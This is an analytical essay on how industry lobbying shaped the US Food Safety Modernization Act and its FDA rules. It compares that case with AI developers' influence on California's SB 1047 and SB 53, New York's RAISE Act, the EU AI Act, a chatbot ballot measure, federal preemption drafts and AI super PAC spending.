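| Inspection frequency | 2007: more inspections, based on risk. 2008: opposed rigid schedules. 2009: focus on the riskiest facilities | High-risk plants at least every 6 to 12 months, other plants every 18 months to three years, warehouses every five years | High-risk facilities at least every three years and others every five, after a longer first round |

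The GMA got what it wanted in the first five rows, but this is less impressive because others wanted most of the same things. The FDA and CSPI had also asked for preventive controls and recall powers, and CSPI and the growers' own associations wanted produce standards. The exception is expedited entry, which Oldfield lists only among the GMA's proposals and which both chambers adopted.

The other five rows are more informative, because they cover money and enforcement, on which the GMA and the consumer groups disagreed. On these issues, the House bill was closer to CSPI's position and the Senate bill to the GMA's. The Senate bill left out the registration fee and nearly all the civil penalties, and its minimum frequency for FDA visits to high-risk plants was at most a third of the House bill's. The GMA did not get everything it wanted. Congress adopted reinspection fees, which Brackett had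 strongly opposed, and set fixed inspection intervals, though undemanding ones.

Several differences outside the table run the same way:

- Brackett opposed making companies identify the source of all their ingredients. The House bill had a section on country-of-origin labelling and the Senate bill had none.
- The House would have let inspectors read a company's other safety records on a routine visit. The Senate required officials first to have reason to think a food was dangerous.
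- The House wanted the FDA to be able to identify everyone who had handled a food within two business days. The Senate asked for extra records only on high-risk foods, and for pilot projects, which Henry had recommended for produce.
- The House raised the maximum prison term for knowingly selling adulterated food from three years to ten. The Senate left criminal penalties as they were.

The FDA noticed some of these gaps. Its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, told the Senate health committee in October 2009 that Durbin's bill was a "major step in the right direction" but needed effective enforcement mechanisms and lacked a guaranteed source of funding.

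Dooley and Brackett made their objections to the same committee that later amended the Senate bill, which is consistent with GMA influence. But senators may also have had their own reasons to oppose new fees and penalties. Mike Enzi, the committee's senior Republican, helped negotiate the version that senators released in August 2010, and another Republican, Tom Coburn, held the bill up over its cost. If lobbying mostly helps legislators who already agree, as one theory holds, the GMA may have made it easier for such senators to get their way without changing anyone's mind.

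Industry and consumer groups were on the same side of one dispute, over whether private auditors should do the FDA's work in the United States. In April 2008 Representative John Dingell circulated a draft that would have required every food facility, foreign or domestic, to get a certificate from an agent accredited by the FDA. Brackett objected that this would hand public duties to a private "shadow" government. Consumer groups also opposed replacing the FDA with private auditors at home, because auditors had given high ratings to the peanut company and the Iowa egg farms. The FDA, which was short of inspectors, had proposed using accredited auditors both at home and abroad. The auditing industry had lobbied for a larger role, but Congress confined accredited auditors to imports.

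### How the registration fee disappeared

The FDA stood to gain substantial revenue from the registration fee. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that all the fees in the House bill would raise $1.4 billion over five years, compared with $241 million for those in the Senate bill. Dooley opposed the fee, arguing that taxpayers should pay for safe food because it benefits everyone, much as national defence does. Some consumer advocates also disliked industry fees in principle, because inspectors' salaries would depend on the companies they inspect, but these advocates objected less to a registration fee than to other kinds.

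Most people following the bill expected the House's fee to survive. When the two chambers pass different bills, a joint committee usually negotiates a single text, and the trade press reported in October 2009 that the fee would probably survive this negotiation. But the Senate spent the following months on health care reform and did not vote on food safety until 30 November 2010. By then Republicans had won the House and would take control in January, and supporters thought the bill would die if it did not pass before then. There was no time for a joint committee, so the House had to accept the Senate's text whole, without the fee.

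The Constitution requires revenue bills to begin in the House, and the Senate's bill contained some fees, such as those for reinspections. Senators therefore moved the text into an unrelated bill that the House had already passed, and voted again. Dingell, who had introduced the House's food safety bill, had complained that the Senate's version left out fees that were in his bill and exempted small farms, but he had no chance to negotiate over either. Some summaries of the Act still say that it charges each facility $500 a year, but only the House's bill included that fee.

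Oldfield attributes the loss of the fee to this delay. The delay explains why the House could not restore the fee, but not why the Senate had left it out. Two obvious possible reasons are the GMA's opposition and many senators' reluctance to vote for anything that resembled a tax. The evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

The GMA's opposition to the fee also counts against the view that its main aim was to burden small competitors. The flat $500 charge would have weighed more on small plants, and under the cap a company would have paid nothing extra for its 351st facility. Large firms trying to raise their rivals' costs therefore had some reason to welcome the fee. The GMA fought it, which suggests that its members did not want to pay, or feared that Congress would raise the amount later.

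### Why the small-farm exemption passed

The FDA, the consumer groups and most of the large industry associations opposed the exemption that Senators Tester and Hagan proposed. Its supporters won because they could threaten to stop the bill.

The National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, an alliance of groups that promote small and environmentally friendly farming, led the campaign. Its members feared that the FDA would write rules for industrial farms and apply them to everybody. They had grounds for this, because small growers and conservation groups had objected to the cost and environmental effects of the rules in the leafy greens agreements. The coalition entered the debate late, after both chambers had held many hearings and negotiators had begun to agree on wording. It found few allies in the House. But on 29 July 2009 the House bill unexpectedly failed under a fast procedure that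 requires a two-thirds majority. It passed the next day under the ordinary rules, by 283 votes to 142, but the coalition now had proof that the bill was vulnerable.

In the Senate, the coalition had help from legislators who wanted no new regulation. They would not vote for the bill whatever it contained, which made each remaining vote more important to its supporters. Delay was also dangerous because control of the House was about to change. Oldfield thinks that if there had been more time and the small-farm groups had been involved earlier, Congress might have agreed on something more acceptable to everyone, such as lighter rules for smaller businesses or help with meeting the full rules.

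Tester's September 2010 version would have counted restaurants and shops up to 400 miles away as local customers, but the final text reduced the distance to 275 miles. An exempt food business must still show either that it has identified its hazards and is controlling them, or that it complies with state and local food safety law. It must also give customers its name and address, and the FDA can withdraw the exemption after an outbreak.

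Nobody knew how many businesses would qualify for the exemption. Johnson and colleagues report that in 2007 about 35 percent of American food manufacturing plants, including more than half of the bakeries and tortilla makers, belonged to businesses with sales under $500,000. About 95 percent of farms were below the same limit. But the exemption also depends on who buys the food, and no data existed on how many businesses met that condition. The FDA could separately exempt "very small" food businesses under a definition it had yet to write.

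Oldfield points out that small farms were also an industry facing regulation, so their success could be called a classic case of capture. That description is reasonable because the farms obtained a change in the text against the advice of the agency and the main consumer groups, and the evidence that they caused it is better than the evidence for anything the GMA achieved. Whether the change harmed the public depends on how dangerous the exempt food is. The farms' advocates said that short supply chains carry different risks, which other methods can manage better. Consumer groups replied that sales volume is a poor guide to risk and that some exempt foods could be hazardous.

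### Lobbyists and single clauses

Senate lobbying records show that the GMA was one of at least 221 organisations that hired a total of 77 lobbying firms to work on details of the Act (Becker, 2010, *For Food-Safety Overhaul, Lobbyists Rushed To the Table*). Some, including the GMA, the National Restaurant Association, Abbott Laboratories and the brewer Anheuser-Busch, hired several firms at once, and many also sent their own staff to lobby.

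A count like this measures activity, not success. It does make it less likely that the GMA alone wrote the Act, since so many others wanted changes. Some of the names also match narrow provisions. The Act exempts alcohol producers from most of its requirements, but not from registration or recalls. Abbott made infant formula, and the House bill had a section on infant formula that the Senate's lacked. Neither match proves that a company got the wording it wanted. But a firm with one product to protect may care about a single clause that few others will read, and that kind of influence would not show up in a debate over who wrote "the law".

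The larger organisations relied on alliances. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large non-profit foundation, paid for much of the consumer groups' campaign, which brought victims of food poisoning to Washington to speak to legislators. The GMA hired Scott Faber, a lobbyist who had worked for the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation. One of Oldfield's interviewees said this background gave Faber a very good reputation with the consumer groups. A critic could say the GMA hired him to benefit from the consumer groups' credibility, but the appointment also gave the GMA a main negotiator who understood what those groups would not give up.

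### Two bills with clearer evidence of industry drafting

Documents sometimes show an industry's part in writing a bill. In 2013 the House considered a bill to let banks keep more of their trading in swaps, a type of financial contract, inside units that benefit from federal deposit insurance. The New York Times obtained emails showing that more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected recommendations from the bank Citigroup. Legislators had copied two important paragraphs almost word for word. The House passed the bill, and Congress enacted a version of it in a spending law in December 2014.

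The second case is less certain. In 2015 Senators Tom Udall and David Vitter were promoting a bill to reform chemical regulation. Hearst's newspapers reported that hidden data in the file of a draft named the American Chemistry Council, the chemical makers' trade group, as its origin. Udall's office replied that the ​document had started in his office, that staff had sent it to several interested groups, and that somebody at the council had probably saved a copy and returned it. File data can show whose software saved a document, but not how much of it that person wrote.

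Neither Oldfield's study nor the GMA's testimony contains anything like the Citigroup emails. The GMA's requests are lists of aims with hardly any legal wording. Similar emails about the FSMA might exist but not be public. On the available evidence, though, "largely crafted" accurately describes Citigroup's part in the swaps bill but exaggerates the GMA's part in the food law.

### Capture, expertise or both

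The case for capture is therefore strongest on money and enforcement. Consumer groups and the FDA had publicly said what they thought the agency needed, the GMA had objected, and the final text was closer to the GMA's view than the House bill had been. This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, but the case still lacks proof that the GMA's efforts, rather than the senators' own views, caused the Senate's choices, and that the House's version would have served the public better.

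The case for expertise is strongest on prevention. Outside scientists had recommended hazard plans long before the GMA did, so the public did not have to rely on the industry's judgment of their value. The FDA could also judge the proposals. In 2007 it had created a senior post for food protection and asked the holder, David Acheson, to work out what powers and resources the agency needed. CSPI had its own specialists. Legislators could compare the GMA's requests with two other detailed plans, which left them much better placed than if they had seen only the industry's draft.

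The Act also left some things out. Oldfield notes that retailers have the most power over how suppliers work, but use contracts to pass much of the cost of lawsuits over contaminated food back to those suppliers. The Act did little to change this. Senator Dianne Feinstein tried and failed to add restrictions on bisphenol A, a chemical in can linings and plastic bottles that some scientists suspected of harming health. The House bill would have made the FDA decide whether the chemical's approved uses were safe, but the Senate's text did not mention it. Can makers had argued that they had no suitable substitute, and that canned food could spoil or cause food poisoning without the lining. The omission may have been a favour to can makers or a sensible response to uncertain science.

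Oldfield concludes that corporate interests still dominate the governance of food, and that the Act strengthened them. The Act relies on methods that industry developed, and it left private standards in place alongside the public ones. Many of her interviewees expected large buyers to demand certification from small farms anyway, which would make the exemption worth little to any farm that wanted to sell to them. She also argues that consumer groups, by joining the industry in supporting the Act, helped large food companies recover from their crises and carry on as before.

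Much of this is persuasive as an account of who has power over food. But it would be just as true if CSPI had written every line of the Act, because a supermarket chain can impose its own conditions on suppliers whatever Congress does. Oldfield asks whether the Act redistributed power among companies, government and the public. Most of the people who campaigned for it wanted fewer people to be poisoned, which a law could achieve while leaving the largest companies as powerful as before.

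## AI laws written with developers

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic sent the California legislature a seven-page letter listing the changes it wanted in SB 1047, the state's bill on severe AI risks. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it about three weeks later, so anyone can compare what Anthropic asked for with what it got. Nobody has found a similar document about the food safety law.

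The comparison is useful because people use the word loosely when they say that companies "shaped" a law. A company may have supplied wording, argued for a change that legislators then wrote, or only endorsed a text that others had finished.

### Anthropic's requests on SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Wiener introduced it in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the organisations that develop it or ask a legislator to introduce it. SB 1047's sponsors were advocacy groups, and none was an AI company. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaigning arm of a non-profit that works on catastrophic AI risks.

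The early text required a developer to write a safety plan and to test its models well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they would not cause a catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance. The state could sue a company for an inadequate plan even if nothing had gone wrong.

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support this version, though it agreed with much of the reasoning. It said that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risks, and that the law should make them publish safety plans and be honest about them. But it did not want the state to decide what the plans contained, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic had spent months writing its own plan and still found many ambiguities the first time it applied the plan to a product. It proposed letting companies write what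 they thought best, and making them share liability if a plan that fell short of best practice contributed to a catastrophe.

The point about ambiguities reflects useful expertise that no legislator could have supplied. The conclusion is more debatable. A court can't recover more money than a company has, so the threat of a lawsuit deters least where the damage would be greatest. Anthropic also saw an advantage in letting sceptics choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril", but that choice would put other people at risk too.

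Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed the resulting changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. On the main points, the letter and the bill compare as follows:

| Clause | Anthropic's request | Before the August amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Before any harm, only for failing to publish or follow a plan, lying about it, or creating an imminent risk of catastrophe | State could sue over an inadequate plan before any harm | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
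| Outside audits | None | Required | Required, with binding rules for auditors |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Who is covered | Same thresholds, which the state could only raise; no duties for modifying another company's model for less than $10 million | Models above $100 million and 10²⁶ operations | Same, with a permanent $10 million threshold for modifying models |

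Anthropic won several other changes. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, a rule on uniform pricing and the penalty of perjury. He also made the quality of a company's plan a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care. But he kept the requirement that large computing centres check their customers, which Anthropic had wanted to remove. He moved the Division's main powers to an existing agency instead of abolishing them, and enlarged the board overseeing this work from five members to nine. He cut penalties further than Anthropic had asked, since Anthropic would have kept them for companies that published no plan or lied about their plan.

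In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but was not certain. According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting duties.

Anthropic was not solely responsible for the amendments. A news report from the time, *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, describes them as concessions to critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google that also reflected some of Anthropic's suggestions. The letter mostly describes changes and contains little legal wording. Together, the letter and the amended bill show specific lobbying followed by matching amendments. This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for the Grocery Manufacturers Association, but weaker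 than the Citigroup emails provide for the swaps bill. The best sign of direct borrowing is the $10 million figure for modified models, which appears in both the letter and the amended bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. The veto gave the developers that had opposed the bill the outcome they wanted, and Anthropic's compromise never took effect.

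### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

After the veto, Newsom asked a panel of experts how the state should regulate advanced models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the panel, which in June 2025 recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces SB 53 to this report, though Carnegie is hardly neutral because its president helped lead the panel. The California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Both accounts could be true if the groups turned the panel's advice into a bill.

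Neither account mentions a developer, but one developer's published proposal did affect the text. On 7 July 2025 Anthropic released its own outline of a transparency law for AI companies. LegiScan's *CA SB53* dates Wiener's amendment of SB 53 to the next day. The bill had mainly concerned whistleblowers and a public computing centre, and the amendment added a requirement that large developers publish safety plans. Because the two texts came out a day apart, neither side is likely to have copied the other unless somebody had shared a draft, and both were following the panel's lead.

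A week later the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a clause exempting companies with yearly revenue of $100 million or less. Its staff noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure. This links the number to a developer, but the committee found it in a public document and used it for its own reason, to spare start-ups.

The committee also made the bill stricter by adding yearly outside audits from 2030, fines of up to $10 million, and a duty to report imminent dangers to life within 24 hours. On 5 September Wiener cut the bill back. In its later analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed more than a dozen changes that it said were meant "to address opposition concerns".

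| Clause | Developers' position | Text of July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Trade groups called $1 million excessive for paperwork errors and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes | From $10,000 for minor, unknowing violations to $10 million for repeated, knowing ones that endanger life | Up to $1 million for each violation, depending on severity |
| Outside audits | Opponents objected; Anthropic's letter of support does not mention audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
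| Incident reports | In 2024 Anthropic had asked for 15 days; trade groups wanted more flexibility | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same deadlines, but fewer events count |
| Who is covered | Anthropic proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million; trade groups opposed thresholds based on a company's size | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in revenue | Full duties above $500 million in revenue, basic duties below |

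Some of these changes also made the law stricter for developers. Under the July text, a company that published a report late risked a fine of at most $10,000, and for a first offence it had 30 days to correct the problem. The final law has a single maximum of $1 million, so a small error could now bring a larger fine. Developers with revenue below $100 million had no duties under the July text, but they must now publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

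Other changes only weakened the bill. They removed the audits and the whistleblower protection for contractors, who include outside testers. The July text would have required a company to report any theft of its model, but now a company has to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

It is unclear who wrote these amendments. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the newspaper asked who had made individual line edits, Wiener's staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions". Technical assistance could mean anything from explaining a term to writing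 a paragraph. It is the sort of help Hall and Deardorff describe, in which a lobbyist saves a friendly legislator time.

### What Anthropic gained between the two bills

SB 53 is much closer to Anthropic's 2024 letter than SB 1047 was. Wiener had kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports in SB 1047, but SB 53 allows the 15 days that Anthropic wanted. Anthropic had also asked him to remove contractors from the whistleblower rules, and the September amendments did so. As Anthropic had requested, SB 53 creates no new regulator and requires a published safety plan, with secrets removed, but does not set standards for what the plan must achieve.

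Anthropic had proposed a trade in which the state would interfere less before a catastrophe and developers would face more liability after one. SB 53 has the lighter supervision but leaves out the new liability, which was a large part of the proposal. Anthropic supported the bill anyway. The offer may still have been sincere, because a company can reasonably accept a bill that contains only some of what it proposed. But a legislator who had accepted light supervision in exchange for more liability would have had good reason to object.

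Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. In its letter of support, which the privacy committee reprinted, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, said the bill would turn voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law.

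According to the theory of raising rivals' costs, large firms may support a law that mostly requires what they already do because it burdens their competitors. That theory fits SB 53 poorly because the law exempts small developers from its expensive duties. Anthropic gave a different reason for wanting the law. It argued that as models become more powerful, companies will be tempted to cut back their safety work and disclosures to compete, and that a legal duty would stop them. Large food makers had a similar reason to want competitors held to a common minimum. Preventing such cutbacks in AI also serves the public, as long as the practices the law preserves are good enough.

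The evidence for capture is strongest on audits. The expert panel had stressed independent evaluation, the July text provided for it, opponents objected, and Wiener removed it. That meets Carpenter and Moss's requirements better than most of the food safety law does, but it is still uncertain why Wiener removed the audits. Newsom had vetoed his previous bill, so he had reason to offer a narrower one whatever any company told him. People who commented on the panel's draft report had also raised an honest objection, warning that few qualified AI auditors existed. The committee had already addressed this by delaying the audits until 2030.

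### Developers on different sides

Developers disagreed about SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. One of their main complaints was that it exempted small companies. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had built an influential model without the resources of the largest American companies, and they quoted the expert panel, which had advised against thresholds based on a company's size. But Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies.

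The large produce growers had made the same argument about small farms, and the same doubt about motive applies. In this case, though, independent experts agreed with the trade groups. The revenue threshold departs from the panel's advice, and it helps smaller developers and their investors, not the largest firms.

Some companies also seem to have had more than one position. The Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed the bill, as Gizmodo reported. After Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step", in a statement quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta may have changed its mind because the September text was milder. But belonging to a trade group also lets a company oppose a bill without doing so in its own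 name.

OpenAI took a third approach, asking the state to treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European standards. The news report *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* describes how OpenAI urged Newsom to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies" in a letter that did not name the bill. The final law partly does what OpenAI wanted by allowing a state office to accept federal rules that are at least as strict. That clause was not in the July text, but OpenAI is not its only possible source, since Anthropic had also said it would prefer federal rules.

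### New York adopts California's text

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier version had also required independent audits.

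Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to sign or veto the RAISE Act. According to City & State (2025), she opened negotiations with a text that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes her reported threat to veto the bill if legislators refused to replace it. New York governors often sign a bill in return for a promise that the legislature will amend it soon after, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms on 19 December.

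Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that legislators introduced the promised changes on 6 January 2026. Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The amended law's main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, as California's do. It reduces the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and enforcement starts in January 2027. Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline and secured a new state office to receive the companies' reports.

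Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the technology industry had pressed for changes. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and welcomed the alignment with California because it would reduce the "patchwork" of state rules. This alignment is beneficial because a company that must follow two nearly identical laws can put more of its effort into safety work, and regulators in both states can compare the same documents.

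But copying also spreads the results of earlier lobbying. The concessions Wiener made to opponents in Sacramento in September became the starting point in Albany, where no developer needed to draft anything. Someone who studied only the New York negotiations would see a governor proposing another state's law and could miss how lobbying had shaped its wording. Lobbyists therefore have much more to gain from influencing the first major statute in a new field than its own territory would suggest.

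### Lobbying on the European Union's AI Act

The European Union had an earlier dispute of this kind. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use and placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring software. It made no special provision for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. When governments and members of the European Parliament moved to cover these models, OpenAI sent officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. Time magazine obtained the paper and reported in June 2023 that the Parliament's text included several amendments OpenAI had proposed. The text did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk.

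The Parliament added separate duties for such models. Mistral, a French start-up, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, then lobbied their governments against strict rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding rules with codes of conduct that companies would write. The final agreement that December kept binding duties, with heavier ones for the most capable models, and left the details to a code of practice. The Act presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is among the most capable.

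OpenAI's paper is documented lobbying that plausibly had an effect, but others shared OpenAI's view, and one could reasonably think that a general-purpose model's risk depends on its use. The later campaign mostly failed, even though three of the EU's largest governments supported it. European officials could also write their own text. The code that followed gave developers a second chance to influence what the duties meant.

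### The ballot measure on children and chatbots

In California, anyone who gathers enough signatures can put a proposed law to the voters, so a company can propose a law it has written without finding a legislator to introduce it. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of media, proposed a ballot measure to protect children from AI chatbots, and OpenAI filed a rival one in late 2025. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while the Common Sense version contained new bans. Each provided that if both passed, the one with more votes would win, so the milder measure could have cancelled the stricter one.

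On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate or check users' ages and to prevent chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence in children. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it had written the combined text. According to a report on MEXC, the merger removed a ban on phones in schools and a clause that would have let families sue large AI companies over harm from chatbots.

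Other child-safety advocates argued in a letter that the measure defined harm too narrowly, limited enforcement and restricted families' legal claims, according to a later report on MEXC. One critic quoted in the report warned that only OpenAI had the legal authority to withdraw the measure or pay for the signatures to qualify it. Both organisations had said they might drop the measure if the legislature acted, and critics told LAist that the threat of a public vote was a way to bargain with legislators.

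Of these cases, OpenAI's first proposal involved the most direct drafting by a developer, since the company filed its own complete legal text. The merged measure is harder to classify because a record of who wrote it would miss most of OpenAI's influence. Even if Common Sense Media wrote every word, it did so while negotiating with a company that could finance a rival measure and, according to critics, could decide whether the joint one reached voters.

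### Federal bills to replace state laws

AI companies generally prefer one national law to many state ones, but they disagree about whether Congress should block state laws before passing a strong law of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later proposals would limit state regulation in exchange for federal safety rules.

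Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed proposal on 4 June 2026. Their House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Those laws would presumably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

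In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that it would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state laws. It was competing with other proposals, and dozens of AI bills were before Congress by then, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

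These drafts seem stricter than what developers would have written for themselves. The House draft brought back the audits that opponents had helped to remove from SB 53, and doubled their frequency. A power to block models would be a much heavier burden than anything in California's or New York's law. But an early draft is poor evidence of what will become law, as the July version of SB 53 showed. Even if Congress passes the audits and blocking powers, they need money, staff and detailed rules before they have any effect, whereas Congress can suspend state laws with a single sentence. The food safety law lost its registration fee, which would have been a secure source of money for inspections. A federal AI law could suspend the states' rules at once and similarly leave the federal agency that takes over short of funds.

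### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections, largely through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, received much of its money from an OpenAI executive and from investors in OpenAI, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aims of the network and its allies as blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who push them. A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its non-profit arm received $20 million from Anthropic.

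*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal records of this spending. According to a summary of its figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in that primary and lost in June. The analysis also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

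Unlike help with drafting, spending on this scale can discourage legislators from introducing a bill at all, because a campaign against one bill's sponsor shows others that they could face the same opposition. Comparing drafts would not reveal this effect. However, the evidence that it has occurred is weak. Bores may have lost for other reasons, some of the money supported him, and he said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

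The networks were more cautious in the general election, putting only 5 percent of their direct spending into competitive races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost. Public First, which had an obvious interest in saying so, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But a state legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next AI safety bill may pay more attention to what happened to Bores.

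## How the food industry shaped the FDA's detailed rules

Section 103 of the FSMA requires food companies to verify that their safety controls work. It lists testing as one way to do this, but Congress left the FDA to decide which factories must test, how closely they must check their suppliers and which records inspectors may see. These choices largely determined how much the law would cost companies and how well it would protect the public. Such details get less attention than a vote in Congress, and most of the people who follow them work for the industry.

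Food Safety News' *Behind Closed Doors* reports that the Sunlight Foundation, a group that campaigned for open government, obtained two years of meeting records from the FDA's food centre. By the foundation's count, industry representatives attended 78 percent of the meetings and consumer groups 18 percent. Some of the meetings concerned other subjects, such as energy drinks and arsenic in rice, and attending a meeting does not necessarily change a rule. But the imbalance is probably common. Oldfield cites a 2011 study of the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on toxic air pollutants, in which Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters found that industry also had far more contact with the agency than public interest groups did.

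### From the statute to the final rule

The FSMA needed several sets of rules. The one that matters most here covers preventive controls in factories that make human food, and it took the FDA more than four years:

1. In 2011 the FDA held hearings and asked for comments before it had published any text.
2. In November 2011 it sent a draft to the White House budget office, which reviews major federal rules and weighs their costs and benefits. The review lasted more than a year.
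3. In January 2013 it published a proposed rule and took comments.
4. In September 2014 it published a revised proposal and took comments on the parts it had changed.
5. In September 2015 it published the final rule, with replies to more than 700 numbered groups of comments.

The industry was involved from the start. In May 2011 a working group at the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, wrote to the FDA's commissioner. Its 20 members included the GMA, Coca-Cola and the big produce associations. *Industry Groups Weigh in on FDA Rule-Making* (Rothschild, 2011) reports that the group asked the FDA to choose the least burdensome approaches, keep consulting the industry and show that its rules measurably reduced illness. The last request is hard to meet. Three years later the FDA still lacked the information to estimate fully how much illness its rule would prevent.

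The FDA also went well beyond the hearings and comments that the law required. Its officials travelled the country to hear from small farmers, large growers, manufacturers and brewers, and met regularly with consumer groups. Oldfield found that people on all sides thought the agency had made a real effort to respond to them. The GMA's remark that "FDA listened" is therefore weaker evidence of industry influence than it may seem, because the GMA's opponents also thought the agency had listened.

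### What the White House removed

The draft the FDA sent to the White House on 17 November 2011 would have required factories to test finished products and monitor their premises for dangerous bacteria, according to HuffPost's *Food Safety Modernization Act Testing Requirement Axed In White House Review*. Neither requirement was in the proposal the FDA published in January 2013. White House reviewers also cut requirements to approve and check suppliers and to review customers' complaints, according to Food Safety News' *Documents Show OMB Weakened FDA's Food Safety Rules*, which describes the tracked changes the health department later posted online. The FDA moved its case for testing and supplier checks to an appendix and asked the public whether to require them.

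The Center for Progressive Reform's *FDA's preventive controls rule*, a critique from a think tank that favours stronger regulation, adds staff training and certain sanitation practices to the list of cuts. It points out that the FDA's own research had found the main causes of contaminated processed food to be poor training, poor sanitation, weak control of suppliers and a lack of environmental monitoring. The reviewers removed requirements aimed at all four.

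The reviewers' reasons are less clear. A lawyer at CSPI accused the White House of protecting corporate profits. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle blamed election-year politics. David Acheson, the FDA's former food protection chief and by then a consultant, thought the aim was to get the rule out "with acceptable political economics". The tracked changes record which words the reviewers cut, but not who, if anyone, had asked them to. Center for Effective Government's *Food Safety Rules the Latest to be Weakened During Regulatory Review* notes that the changes became public only because the FDA obeyed a disclosure requirement.

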